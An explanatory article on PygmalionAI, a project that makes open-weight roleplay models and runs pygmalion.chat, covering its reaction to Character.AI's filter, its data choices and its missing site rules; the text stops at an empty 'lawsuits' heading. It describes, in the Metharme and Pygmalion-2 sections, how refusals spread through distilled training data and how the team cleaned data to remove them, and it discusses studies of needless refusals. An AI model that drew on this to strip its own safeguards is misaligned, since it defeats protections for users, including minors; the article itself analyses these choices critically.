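# PygmalionAI's position on content filtering and its own chat website

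## Character.AI's filter and the founding of PygmalionAI, 2022 to early 2023

PygmalionAI, which began as a volunteer project and later became a company, makes language models for roleplay chat. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machine. Users of other chatbot services started the project in late 2022 because they objected to the limits those services imposed. They most likely had in mind Character.AI, a website where people talk to invented or imitated characters. PygmalionAI has since opened its own chat website, pygmalion.chat, and has had to write rules for it.

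A roleplay chatbot answers in the voice of a character. Someone writes a short description of the character, perhaps with a few sample lines of dialogue, and software gives a language model this text, followed by the conversation so far. The model predicts how the text would continue, which produces the character's next line. The software then adds the user's reply to the text, and the model continues again. The same procedure can produce a language tutor or a murderer in a detective story, depending on the description.

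### Filter, refusal and moderation

Suppose a user is writing a fairy tale with a chatbot that plays a wicked baron. In the plot, the baron threatens to burn down a mill unless the miller pays by Friday, but the company that runs the chatbot does not allow threats.

A content filter is separate from the chat model. It checks the replies the model writes, and if it classifies one as breaking the rules, the user sees a notice instead. Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, recorded one such notice on Character.AI: "Sometimes the AI generates a reply that doesn't meet our guidelines."

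A refusal comes from the model itself, which learned in training to decline certain requests. Instead of making the threat, the baron apologises or drops out of character to suggest a gentler plot. The operator cannot simply switch this behaviour off. Changing it requires fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

Moderators are people who enforce written rules, usually after someone has broken them. For example, if the baron threatens the miller, someone may report the character, and a moderator may then delete it or suspend its creator's account.

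The important difference between these controls for PygmalionAI is who can remove them. Filters and moderators are part of a hosted service, a website that runs the model on its operator's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets neither, but any tendency to refuse requests is in the model's parameters and is downloaded with them. Someone who opposes "filtering" may therefore oppose all of these controls or only one, and complaints about Character.AI often did not distinguish between them.

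In fairness to the users who complained, they could not always tell whether training or a filter had shaped a reply. Android Authority, a technology site, described Character.AI's villains as fairly polite even when they should have been losing their temper and threatening people. That looks like the result of training, since a filter blocks rude lines and doesn't write polite ones. But a system that discarded rude drafts until the model produced a mild one would look the same to the user.

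### What Character.AI banned, and why

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, engineers who had worked on Google's chatbot LaMDA, opened a public test version of Character.AI in September 2022. Tiku (2022) reported in the Washington Post article *'Chat' with Musk, Trump or Xi* that the test version logged hundreds of thousands of user interactions in its first three weeks. Google was keeping LaMDA closed while it worked on safeguards, and the founders presented their start-up as taking the opposite approach. Shazeer told Tiku that he loved "presenting language models in a very raw form".

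The models were already somewhat restricted. Tiku asked characters modelled on Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Satan which race was best, got similar answers about equality and diversity, and concluded that the company had tried to remove racial bias from the model. An earlier Hitler character was no longer available. When asked about restrictions on such characters, Shazeer said the company was working on it, but added that a bot that acts suicidal could help train a therapist. Some users were already annoyed, at this point over politics. One objected that the characters promoted diversity and inclusion, and others thought the AI was biased about Taiwan.

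Tiku's article does not mention a filter on sexual content, so it does not establish whether Character.AI had one at launch. The Character.AI team defended its policy in a long Reddit statement in January 2023, part of which the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2023) quoted that April. The team wrote that pornography was against the terms of service and "will not be supported at any point in the future". It was less definite about the broader category of NSFW ("not safe for work") material, and said that it was constantly reviewing where the boundary lay. It also said that it was working on a wider range of characters, because "villain Characters should not always be calm and polite".

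So the company banned pornography permanently but could change its limits on other content. By 20 February 2023, the sentence on pornography also appeared in Character.AI's FAQ, which Wikipedia's *Character.ai* cites. According to Nerdschalk's *Can You Get Banned From Character AI*, an undated article apparently from the spring of 2023, the terms of service more broadly prohibited "vulgar, obscene, pornographic" and "otherwise objectionable" content, and the last phrase allowed the company to remove almost anything.

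The main source for Character.AI's reasons for the filter is a paraphrase in a Nerdschalk article that is openly hostile to the policy. According to the article, one reason was that allowing sexual chat might attract people who wanted the site for nothing else. The company also feared that violent conversations might lead younger, suggestible users to harm themselves or others. The wording is Nerdschalk's, but as an opponent of the policy, it had little motive to make the company's reasons sound better.

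Other reporting from the time makes the worry about young users plausible. In *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion*, a Bloomberg report from July, Metz (2023) put the site at close to 200 million visits a month and observed that its user base "skews young". On the No Priors podcast episode *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023), Shazeer said that people who sent a message on a given day were active for about two hours, and that many came because they were lonely or troubled. A character called Psychologist had received 30 million messages by the time of Metz's report, which worried a clinical psychologist whom Metz interviewed. Shazeer and De Freitas had reason to know the risk, because at Google they had co-written the paper on LaMDA, which warned that people extend social expectations to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine.

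Character.AI may also have had a commercial motive. Replika, an older companion app with more than 250,000 paying subscribers, had allowed sexual chat and then withdrawn it, which enraged many of its users. PiunikaWeb speculated that Character.AI was deliberately avoiding what had made Replika popular, and predicted that it would give in and sell adult chat to subscribers. The company was still ruling this out when 404 Media asked in 2024.

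### What the users complained of

The best-known demand was for an NSFW toggle, a setting that would let users turn the filter off. PiunikaWeb reported on 17 April 2023 that a petition for one had gathered over 20,000 signatures in three months. Wikipedia's article cites a PiunikaWeb headline from three days earlier that gives nearly 5,000. The two figures may belong to different petitions, and neither is a reliable measure of how many users cared. According to The Decoder's *Unicorn startup Character.AI struggles with waifus and copyrights*, Shazeer found a protester outside his Palo Alto home with the message "Free the waifus". A waifu is a female anime or manga character whom a fan treats as a romantic partner.

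Other complaints had nothing to do with pornography. Nerdschalk's writer argued that the filter slowed conversations, made replies duller and took company away from people who had little of it elsewhere. In 2024, users who said they had no interest in erotic roleplay told 404 Media that the filter interrupted their stories. Character.AI had already conceded in January 2023, with its remark about polite villains, that its controls caught or softened some harmless fiction.

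Users also objected to how the company's forums were moderated, a complaint that even supporters of the filter could share. Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture, records that the developers did not allow discussion of the filter on the official Reddit forum, and that users set up separate forums for it. Nerdschalk reported that moderators banned people for suggesting looser filters in community polls and hid other users' posts, but it was much less certain that the company had banned anyone from the chat service itself.

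Critics of the filter could cite Shazeer's own description of the product. He told the No Priors podcast that with such a flexible technology "you really just wanna put the user in control", and The Decoder quotes him as saying of users, "They can decide what to do with it." These statements don't strictly contradict the filter, because on the podcast he was talking about purposes, such as brainstorming, fun or emotional support, and a company can leave the purpose open while excluding a class of content. But a user whose story had just been replaced by a notice could understandably miss that distinction.

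The demand for a toggle is harder to assess than the complaint about villains. A toggle would address the company's worry about young users only if the site could tell which users were adults, and Character.AI's stricter age rules came years later. It would not address the worry that sexual chat would change who came to the site.

### The founding FAQ

PygmalionAI's founders instead built their own model, and they explain why only very briefly. The project's *Pygmalion Guide and FAQ*, published on 21 December 2022 and last edited on 5 July 2023, traces the group to two boards of the anonymous forum 4chan, /vt/ (for fans of virtual YouTubers) and /g/ (technology). The founders describe themselves there as people "deprived of freedom by other chatbot services" who came together to make a conversational AI.

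This is the most direct statement of a user-freedom view from the project's early period, but the founders did not name Character.AI in it or specify whether the freedom they had lost was to write sexual scenes, write violent ones or complain on a forum. They also did not argue that a chat service should have no rules.

The date of the phrase is also uncertain. The same paragraph presents Pygmalion-13B and Metharme-13B as the project's leading models. Neither existed in December 2022, so somebody rewrote at least part of the passage in 2023. The words about freedom may also be later, in which case the plural "services" could well include Replika.

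The developers went by the names 0x000011b, Alpin Dale, Tear Gosling and Tav. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 0x000011b listed only "Researching dialogue models" as an interest. One sentence in an FAQ should not be taken as the developers' full thinking on filters. If any of them argued against filters at greater length in those months, they probably did so on Reddit, on GitHub or in the project's documentation. It would be a worse mistake to attribute the views of Character.AI's users to PygmalionAI, since the petitioners, the protester in Palo Alto and Nerdschalk's writer, who called the hiding of posts a "form of tyranny", were not speaking for the project.

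The rest of the guide describes two ways to use the models. Readers with some technical knowledge could run them at home, though a 6-billion-parameter model at full precision required a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Everyone else could use Agnaistic, a chat website that required no registration and kept chats anonymous. It ran Pygmalion-6B on the Kobold Horde, a network of volunteers who lend their graphics cards to strangers. Character.AI raised $150 million in spring 2023, while Pygmalion's developers worked for free in their spare time. A page of links, PygmalionAI (2023), asks readers for patience for that reason.

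### Pygmalion-6B and its warning

PygmalionAI's undated model card, *Pygmalion 6B*, describes the model as a "proof-of-concept". It is based on GPT-J-6B, a general text model with about six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI had released openly. The developers took a version of GPT-J-6B that had already been fine-tuned once for conversation and trained it further on 56 MB of dialogue, some real and some partly machine-generated. The project collected chat logs from Character.AI users, but the card does not identify the sources of the dialogue.

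The training ran for about 5,000 steps on four graphics processors and covered some 48.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. At roughly four characters to a token, the 56 MB of dialogue comes to about 14 million tokens, so the model probably went through it three or four times. The job was small enough for hobbyists. There were also no refusals to remove, because GPT-J-6B was a plain text predictor that EleutherAI had never trained to refuse. A villain played by Pygmalion-6B could threaten the miller because nobody had trained the model not to and no filter checked its output.

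Near the top of the card, the developers warned in bold type that the model is not suitable for minors and "will output X-rated content under certain circumstances". They did not present this as an attraction or promise to correct it. Under "Known issues", they admitted that they "haven't played around with the model enough" to list any. The warning shows that the developers knew about the sexual output and released the model anyway, but not that they built it for that purpose, although many people outside the project wanted such a model.

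A warning of this kind can inform an adult choosing a model, or a parent who happens to look. It can also alert anyone planning to offer the model to the public, who can then add a filter or an age check (any means of keeping minors out, from a self-declared birth date to proof of identity). But it doesn't show who is downloading the file, and copies can be shared without it. PygmalionAI released the model under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which adds a little protection by forbidding, among other things, the use of a model to exploit or harm minors. But the developers can enforce the licence only against someone they can identify and are willing to pursue. They can't see a person chatting at home on a downloaded copy, and such a person is unlikely to be worth a lawsuit.

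Many users could have used the model without seeing the warning, which was on the model card, a page relevant mainly to people who download models. The July 2023 version of the FAQ contains no warning about minors. It lists Agnaistic as the easiest way for beginners to use Pygmalion-6B and notes that they don't need to register. A fifteen-year-old who followed that advice would have bypassed the model card, and any age check would have been up to Agnaistic.

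## Training models not to refuse, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, PygmalionAI confirmed that it had trained Pygmalion-6B on Character.AI chats that users had copied and given to the project. The model was intended for people who disliked Character.AI's limits, and its training data included responses from Character.AI's own model. The developers' later choices of training data show more about their attitude to limits than the one sentence on freedom in their FAQ.

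### PIPPA, the donated chats

Two of the developers, Gosling and Dale (2023), published part of the collection as *PIPPA*, short for Personal Interaction Pairs between People and AI. It contains 25,940 conversations with 1,254 personas, or about a million messages. Half of the conversations had no more than ten turns, but the longest had 11,491. Anime, fantasy and action were the most common character categories, which Gosling and Dale attributed to the tastes of their own community.

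The developer 0x000011b began collecting chats in December 2022 with a userscript, a small program that runs in the browser on top of another website. The script extracted a user's chats and the character descriptions from Character.AI, and the user then submitted the file to a central server. It stopped working when Character.AI changed its site.

Gosling and Dale wrote that contributors could "opt out" of the public release, and that PIPPA contains only logs whose contributors had "explicitly granted permission" for publication. Both descriptions are accurate if the form made everyone choose. If the form's default was to publish, the second overstates the consent of anyone who overlooked the setting. The contributors were anonymous, and Character.AI had many young users, so some who gave permission may have been minors. The paper mentions no permission from Character.AI, whose model generated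 the characters' side of every conversation.

The developers scanned the public logs for personal details and removed or altered what they found, but acknowledged that some might remain. They did not check the logs exhaustively for anything else, and warned of "potential instances of unsuitable or inappropriate material". As volunteers, they could hardly have checked every message by hand, which would have taken one person about 2,900 hours at ten seconds a message. But they could probably have run a rough automatic search for the worst material, since they had already scanned the whole public set once.

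PIPPA had another limitation for a project opposed to filtering. Users never saw the replies that Character.AI's filter blocked, and those replies presumably never reached the logs, so the dataset contains only what the filter allowed.

### Why Metharme refused

Pygmalion-6B could hold a conversation but had little training in following instructions. The team tried to add this ability in its next line of models, Metharme. For example, a user could tell the model in ordinary English to run a text adventure with three choices at each turn. According to the model card, preserved in Neko-Institute-of-Science's copy on Hugging Face, *metharme 7b*, the team fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on general instruction data mixed with roleplay, stories and conversations.

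When PygmalionAI announced Metharme's successor, Pygmalion-2, in September 2023, it wrote that many of Metharme's responses seemed "soulless" and that the models were often reluctant to play particular scenes, or refused outright. The team blamed an "undesired alignment" from "improperly cleaned training data". Alignment here means the moral caution that companies train into their chatbots. PygmalionAI did not specify in the announcement which scenes the models declined or which dataset was at fault.

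The likely mechanism is the way developers collected instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers. Having people write the answers is slow and expensive, so in 2023 many developers of small models used a large commercial model instead. They sent it thousands of requests, saved its answers and fine-tuned their own models on the pairs. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student.

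The teacher may reply to a request for a threatening letter by saying that it is sorry but cannot help. If nobody deletes this pair, fine-tuning treats it like any other and adjusts the student's parameters to make that reply slightly more probable after that request. The student also generalises from its examples, so it can start refusing similar requests, such as one for the wicked baron's speech to the miller, even if nobody intended that. Because a language model continues from its own words, once it has written "I'm sorry" it will probably go on to refuse.

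Other researchers have produced the effect on purpose. *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (2024) describes how to fine-tune a student model on answers from Anthropic's Claude so that the student learns Claude's pattern of refusing. The paper also lists the most common openings of several models' refusals. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 began 52% of its refusals with "I'm sorry", and Vicuna-7B, an open model trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, began 50% that way. This match is weak evidence of copying, since the phrase is ordinary English. Stronger evidence is that Vicuna-7B began another 24% with "As an AI language model", which it is unlikely to have learned from human writers.

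*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that training open models on a stronger model's output improved their style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. This is awkward for a roleplay project because the style and persona a model copies are what its users notice.

PygmalionAI's diagnosis therefore fits what is known about training, although the team did not publish a test of it. The caution may also have come from the Character.AI logs. The team evidently did not suspect the logs, since it used them again in Pygmalion-2. It did so because the community thought Pygmalion-6B, which was trained on the same logs, had the most "soul".

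### The data for Pygmalion-2

PygmalionAI wrote that "if the data shows moral alignment, the model shows moral alignment," and it changed its training data accordingly. The team removed all pure roleplay data generated by OpenAI's models, along with several GPT-made instruction sets that it considered poor. Posts from roleplay forums, some of them NSFW, made up almost a quarter of the new dataset. The team also added "mostly NSFW" stories from a website it did not name, transcripts of text-adventure games, and the part of PIPPA that users had submitted before Pygmalion-6B came out. The full dataset contained 432 million tokens.

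PygmalionAI had asked people's permission before publishing their chats. The announcement doesn't mention asking the forum members or the story writers, whose work was now supposed to give the model its creativity.

The team still used some of OpenAI's output. Most of the instruction data came from OpenOrca, a public collection of language exercises with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team took up to 400,000 of the GPT-4 examples, citing the "pure performance boost". This conflicts less than it might seem with training models not to refuse, because exercises in reasoning or reading comprehension are unlikely to prompt refusals. However, the team did not report searching the answers for refusals. It also kept Airoboros, a dataset made with GPT-4 that contains some roleplay.

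To replace the discarded material, the team turned partly to Claude, which many users found more expressive. Roleplay logs from Claude were only a tiny part of the dataset, but the team also used Claude's answers to instructions. Claude was a strange choice if the aim was to avoid refusals. A year later, *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* used a newer version of Claude as the teacher because it refused so reliably. Switching to Claude could make the prose livelier, but only cleaning the data could keep refusals out.

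### Did it work?

In the announcement, the team listed refusals and dull prose among Metharme's faults and wrote of the whole problem, "Obviously, this had to go." In that sense PygmalionAI set out to make an uncensored model, meaning one that seldom refuses and has no content filter. It is much less clear whether the team succeeded, because it published no count of refusals for either model and did not say that the refusals had stopped.

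It relied on human testers, who tried successive candidates over several months. It also published scores on general benchmarks, which cover subjects such as school science and common sense, but warned readers not to trust them because versions with better scores had sometimes been worse at roleplay. None of these benchmarks measures how often a model refuses to play a scene.

A rough count of refusals would not have been difficult. *SafeSteer* (2026), a paper on safety training, tests for needless refusals by giving models 805 harmless instructions and searching the answers for stock phrases. For one model, it also uses a second language model as a judge because the phrase search makes mistakes. PygmalionAI could have collected a few hundred scenes that Metharme had declined and run both models on them. Roleplay is harder to score than ordinary questions, though. A phrase search could count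 a miller who tells the baron "I'm sorry, I can't pay" as a refusal, and it would miss a model that makes the baron polite instead of openly refusing. Human testers would notice both, but the team did not publish their observations.

Even a clear drop in refusals would have been hard to attribute to the new data. The team had also moved from LLaMA to its successor, Llama-2, and it recommended a prompt that told the model to reply "while staying in character". Either of these could also have reduced refusals.

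The team had even less control over Mythalion 13B, which it released at about the same time. It made this model by blending the parameters of Pygmalion-2 with those of MythoMax, a popular roleplay model that was itself a blend of many others. PygmalionAI could choose the training data for Pygmalion-2 but not for MythoMax. Its testers thought Mythalion's replies were better than MythoMax's, but PygmalionAI did not mention in its announcement whether Mythalion refused less often.

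### From a warning to a disclaimer

PygmalionAI's model cards changed over the same period. On the Pygmalion-6B card, the team had warned that the model was unsuitable for minors but had not restricted its purpose. With Metharme, it introduced a paragraph that it reused for years. In it, the team wrote that the intended use was "fictional writing for entertainment purposes", that anything else was "out of scope", and that the model was therefore "not fine-tuned to be safe and harmless". The team added that the training data included profanity and lewd text, and that the model may produce offensive text even when the prompt contains nothing explicitly offensive.

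The same wording appears on PygmalionAI's cards for *Pygmalion-2 13B*, *Mythalion 13B*, *Pygmalion-3-12B* and *Eleusis-12B*. The chat site SpicyChat sponsored the training of *Pygmalion-2 13B*, and the last two are built on a model from the French company Mistral. A copy of the card for *pygmalion 7b* has "fictional conversation" in place of "fictional writing". The hosting company Featherless dates the release of *Pygmalion-3-12B* to 30 October 2024 (*Pygmalion 3 12B*, 2024) and that of *Eleusis-12B* to 27 January 2025 (*Eleusis 12B*, 2025).

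The disclaimer "not fine-tuned to be safe and harmless" describes what the team had tried to do. It is no evidence that a model seldom refuses, since Metharme already carried it and had picked up caution anyway. The repeated wording also suggests that the team copied the paragraph from one model card to the next without reassessing each model. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues analysed 7,902 projects on Hugging Face and found that documenting a model's risks and evaluating the model tend to go together. PygmalionAI did both for Pygmalion-2, but its published evaluations did not test the risks it had documented.

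Later releases dropped two protections. Their model cards do not mention minors, although the word "lewd" hints at the issue. The licences also became looser. Pygmalion-6B's licence forbade certain harmful uses, as does Meta's Llama-2 licence, which covers Pygmalion-2 and Mythalion. Pygmalion-3 and Eleusis carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict how people use a model. PygmalionAI presented this as staying true to its "open-source roots". Someone who uses Pygmalion-3 for a purpose its developers call "out of scope" is therefore ignoring their advice but not breaking the licence.

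Eleusis seems to be the last model that PygmalionAI released to the public. In September 2026 the team's card still listed Pygmalion-3 as "Our latest roleplaying model", but this is weak evidence because the team hadn't updated the phrase when it released Eleusis. One of the developers uploaded more models to a testing account on Hugging Face after December 2024, but these look like experiments. In October 2026 the only PygmalionAI model listed on OpenRouter's *Pygmalion* page as available through that service was Mythalion, which was three years old.

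### Who should set the limits?

PygmalionAI's model cards state its policy but give very little of the reasoning behind it. A defender of the policy could point out that the same scene may be harmless in one setting and wrong in another. For example, a murderer's threats belong in an adult's detective story but not in a language tutor for children. The developer of an open-weight model cannot know where it will run, whereas the operator of a chat service knows or can find out who its users are, and can add a filter that suits them. A refusal trained into the model affects everyone who uses it, and Metharme's users were stuck with limits that even its developers had not chosen.

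One objection to a disclaimer is that it restrains nobody, least of all a person running the model alone at home. Like the warning on Pygmalion-6B, it can also get lost as copies spread. By the time Hugging Face's page for Eleusis listed 14 blends and 16 compressed versions, other people were writing the documentation. Featherless repeats in its description that Eleusis has had no safety training, but OpenRouter's one-line summary of Mythalion mentions only the models that went into it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that copies of uncensored models remain available after the original is gone, and that developers build many kinds of applications on them, including roleplay.

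The disclaimer also weakens the case for leaving the choice to users. If a model can produce lewd text that nobody asked for, the user has not chosen it. "Fictional writing for entertainment" is also a poor description of what many people do with these characters. It doesn't fit a person who confides in a character every evening, and Shazeer had observed that many of Character.AI's users were lonely or troubled.

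Trained refusals would still restrain most people, who use a model as they find it, although a determined user with the parameters could fine-tune them away. The developers also had more than two options. In the *SafeSteer* experiments, a teacher model refused nearly all of the 805 harmless instructions, yet the student model learned safety from it without refusing as many. The instructions were not roleplay scenes, so the result does not guarantee that a model trained this way could play a baron who threatens millers, and the method came too late for Pygmalion-2. But it makes a narrow limit more plausible, such as a model that refuses sexual scenes involving children and still plays villains properly. Leaving violent plots and adult romance to operators is reasonable, because they can have good reasons to differ about them. It is much harder to think of a good reason for any operator to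 want sexual scenes involving children, and PygmalionAI gives none in its model cards.

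## The hosted website and its rules, 2023 to 2026

PygmalionAI tried to release models that seldom refuse, which left most decisions about limits to whoever ran the models. When it opened its own chat website at pygmalion.chat, it had to make those decisions for the site.

### What an operator takes on

When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the conversation can stay there. On a hosted site, every message goes to the operator, who usually stores the conversation so the user can return to it. The operator then has to decide who may read it and protect it from theft.

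Not every operator manages this. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes reports of data breaches at Muah.AI, a companion site with very little censorship. The breaches exposed chat histories, some of which indicated that people had used the site to create child sexual abuse material. Chats can also remain after the company that collected them fails. In *Character.ai Wants to Sell Millions of User Chats to the Highest Bidder*, Wright (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general are trying to stop the bankrupt company from selling the chats.

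Chat sites usually also publish characters. Users write cards, which are files that describe a character for a chatbot to play (unlike model cards, which document a model). An operator that shows a card to thousands of strangers is distributing it, unlike someone who keeps the card at home, and can also take it down.

A website that takes payments becomes subject to other companies' rules. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes under pressure from payment processors. Courts and regulators can also reach an operator with customers and a bank account much more easily than a person chatting at home.

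### From Colab to pygmalion.chat

PygmalionAI seems to have wanted a website almost from the start. The security company Gridinsoft (2025) listed the domain pygmalion.chat as 918 days old on 24 July 2025, so someone registered it in mid-January 2023, about four weeks after the founding FAQ first appeared.

Until the site opened, people without a powerful graphics card had to run the models on someone else's hardware. Many used Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's processors and shows the results in a browser. Volunteers wrote notebooks, pages of ready-made code that loaded a Pygmalion model and a chat window. By September 2023, Google no longer allowed the text "PygmalionAI" in Colab code. Users attributed this to the computing power the notebooks consumed, not to what people were writing with them. Most of the notebooks got around the block by switching to versions of the models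 under other names, but it showed the risk of relying on free processors from a company with no obligation to the project.

The developers called their planned interface Galatea. In later versions of the Greek myth, this is the name of the statue that Pygmalion carves and falls in love with, and that Aphrodite brings to life. They named the part of the site that would store accounts and characters Paphos, after the couple's child. The notes to Pygmalion's *paphos-backend* describe it as "not usable in any capacity". PygmalionAI's FAQ recommended Agnaistic, a chat site that someone else had developed from the early Galatea code, to beginners. Agnaistic was open to the public while the official site was still a plan.

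In its September 2023 announcement, PygmalionAI repeated the community's running joke about the delays, in which one person asks when the website is coming and another answers, "Two more weeks". It also gave some reasons for them. The developer 0x000011b, whom the rest of the team considered the most capable, had taken leave for personal reasons, and the others had needed time to learn the work. Hardware had also been a problem, because a public site needs enough processors to serve all its visitors at once.

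The announcement included a schedule, with a warning that the dates might slip. One reader took it to mean that character sharing and hosted models would arrive in October. Tav, the project manager, had looked at more than 15 existing chat sites as market research. PygmalionAI thanked one such site, SpicyChat, for funding its "current operations" and future training. SpicyChat may have supported a future competitor because it expected to use the models itself. The company Arc Compute provided some of the graphics processors, and an unnamed donor gave access to faster ones.

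PygmalionAI also wrote Aphrodite, an engine designed to run its models for many users on its website. Aphrodite processes many conversations at once instead of one at a time, and it starts a new request as soon as an earlier one finishes, so the processor is seldom idle. It also divides the memory each conversation needs into small blocks, which wastes less memory.

The website's exact launch date is unknown. It was still unfinished in mid-September 2023. On 11 July 2024 the tool directory Creati.ai added an entry, *Pygmalion AI* (2024), with instructions to sign up at pygmalion.chat and start a chat, so the site probably launched between those dates.

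### What the site offered

*Pygmalion AI* put the new site's traffic between May and July 2024 at about 84,800 visits a month, with an average visit of 76 seconds. Character.AI had been getting more than 2,000 times as many visits a year earlier. Seventy-six seconds is too short for much roleplay, so many visitors probably looked around and left.

In June 2025, PygmalionAI claimed on its landing page to have more than 101,200 users, 1,130 creators, 3,950 cards and 35,000 "open chats". If "creators" means people who had published a card, only about one user in ninety had done so. PygmalionAI did not explain "open chats". If these were conversations that users could resume, about two-thirds of the accounts had none. If they were conversations that others could read, the figure does not show how many people were chatting in private.

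Users could change the look of the page, the style of the replies and the model's settings. They could add pictures or a lorebook to a card. A lorebook is a set of notes about the fictional world that the software can pass to the model. They could also follow creators and "star" cards they liked. The company also sold subscriptions. In May 2026, Findailist's directory entry *PygmalionAI* listed a free plan and two paid ones, Supporter at $9.99 and Patron at $19.99, presumably per month.

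The most important claim about filtering appeared under the heading "Unrestricted Models", where PygmalionAI offered models "hosted by us to provide you unlimited access" to cards, "without any restrictions". This may mean that the models would play any scene, or that users could chat as much as they liked, which is how many subscription services use the word "unlimited". The heading and the project's history support the first reading, but the sentence is advertising and would be a poor guide to what a moderator might delete.

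"Chat privately" is similarly vague. It could mean that other users cannot see a conversation, or that the company's staff cannot read it either. PygmalionAI published the code for the site's pages as *Galatea*, with instructions for running a login service, a database and a file store alongside it. This is a common setup for sites that store user data on central servers. PygmalionAI promised on the landing page that users could back up or delete their data at any time. That would help a user who wants to erase an embarrassing chat, provided that deletion also removes the company's own copies.

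### Is it still open?

Gridinsoft's July 2025 scan found the site running, with a registration form and a means of payment. By December, EliteAi.tools' *PygmalionAI*, another directory entry, showed the site as reachable for all but about an hour of a 30-day period (99.85%). Such monitors usually check only whether a page loads, so the chat service could have been down without affecting the figure.

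On 4 January 2026, PygmalionAI archived the public repository for Galatea, which froze the code. This could mean that the team was closing the site or had moved development somewhere private. The software behind the site was still being updated in May, when SourcePulse's *aphrodite-engine* recorded changes within the previous two days. The installation command still fetched files from an address at pygmalion.chat, but a working download address would not prove that anyone could still chat there.

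No later evidence settles the matter, so whether the site still operates in December 2026 is unknown.

### The missing rules

No public copy of the site's terms of service, content rules or privacy policy has surfaced. These documents would show what PygmalionAI allows as an operator. The landing page of June 2025 did not mention a minimum age, so it is unknown how old users must be and whether anyone checks. The site's rules on sexual content involving minors, on real people and on illegal material are also unknown, as are its labels for adult cards and its penalties for breaking the rules.

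This gap in the record is not evidence that the site had no rules. The site's known features don't show what its rules were either. A registration form may ask for a date of birth or only for an email address. Payment would be a weak age check even if everyone paid, since some teenagers have bank cards, and the free plan required no payment.

*The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of the policies of six romantic AI platforms, found that all six claimed to protect minors and to act against unlawful or inappropriate content. The Chinese platforms verified users' real names, while the English-language ones offered only "minimal, declarative" safeguards, relying largely on statements in their policies. Only one platform, Maoxiang, named a method of reviewing content. PygmalionAI was not in the study, so the findings don't show what its rules were, but they suggest that even a complete set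 of terms might explain very little about enforcement.

The landing page had an FAQ entry headed "What is the stance on NSFW content?", but the answer is missing from the June 2025 copy. The directory EliteAi.tools wrote that the site did not explicitly state a stance. Another directory, Findailist, wrote that the models did not filter any content, including NSFW material, and that users were free to roleplay as they preferred "within legal and ethical boundaries".

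These answers seem to contradict each other, and probably neither comes from PygmalionAI. Both directories copy the company's answer to another question, "What is PygmalionAI about?", word for word. That is also the only answer preserved in the June 2025 copy, most likely because the page showed the others only when a visitor clicked on them. EliteAi.tools seems to have found no visible answer and reported that the company had no stance, while Findailist seems to have written its own answer by expanding on the word "unrestricted". Findailist's phrase about legal and ethical boundaries would be a significant limit if the company had written it, but there is no sign that it did.

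Even a clear rule would leave open whether it covered private chats as well as cards. Moderators can enforce a ban on certain cards by looking at the cards, which are public. To enforce the same ban in private chats, the company would have to read conversations or scan them automatically, and users who took "chat privately" literally would have reason to object. But a rule that covered only cards would be easy to evade. A user could publish a harmless description of a schoolteacher and then steer the conversation anywhere, and there would be no other safeguard if the model seldom refused.

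eSafety points out that Muah.AI is available only through its website, so it is not subject to the app-store rules that block underage users whose accounts have parental restrictions. In 2024, *Pygmalion AI* listed the web as the only platform for pygmalion.chat. If that remained true, Apple's and Google's app-store rules did not supplement whatever age check the site used.

### From volunteers to "our company"

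The founding FAQ described PygmalionAI as a group of anonymous forum users. By September 2023, it had a "core team" whose members still went by handles but had job titles. Alpin and teargosling were lead developers, and Tav managed the project.

The organisation had also acquired partners. Material published with PygmalionAI and Ruliad's *aphrodite-engine* by March 2025 presents the engine as a joint development that powered both organisations' chat platforms. Three months later, an answer in the landing page's FAQ began with "Our company", but text at the bottom of the page still described PygmalionAI as "an open-source project", and the copyright notice named the "PygmalionAI Project".

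A company can run an open-source project, so the two descriptions are compatible. But the page didn't list a registered company name, legal form or country. The domain record lists the owner as Anonymize, LLC, apparently a service that keeps the real owner's name private. The FAQ also had a question about whether PygmalionAI had investors, but that answer is missing too. SpicyChat and Arc Compute gave support, but nothing indicates that either received a share of the business.

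Anonymity mattered little to users when the project only gave away files, but it matters more on a site that holds their conversations and takes their money. Someone with a complaint could email the site, but could not tell from the landing page which legal entity was responsible or which country's law applied.

### Did the position change?

PygmalionAI's position on the models themselves seems to have stayed the same. In January 2025, when the website was already running, it released Eleusis with its usual disclaimer about safety. Five months later it was advertising unrestricted models to subscribers. But the tone had changed from the founders' complaints about losing freedom elsewhere to a company writing about "fun" and offering the lack of restrictions as a feature.

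It is harder to judge whether PygmalionAI kept this position when it moved to a hosted site, because its early statements did not cover the problems that a site creates. PygmalionAI could delete a card that sexualised a real person without contradicting anything it had written about how models should behave. A filter on private chats would be a reversal, since the project grew out of complaints about such filters. There is no evidence that the site had one, but without the site's rules or a test of the service, the advertising is not enough to rule one out.

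Dissatisfied users could export their cards "without lock-in" and use them at home with one of PygmalionAI's open-weight models. This makes any rule on the site less restrictive than the same rule on a service that does not release its model. However, the site also offered "curated" models that may not all have been available to download. Exporting was also least useful to people without a powerful enough computer, who most needed a hosted website.

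## Character.AI's rules compared, 2024 to 2026

Character.AI has left a much fuller record of its rules than PygmalionAI has, partly because families and state governments took it to court.

### The lawsuits

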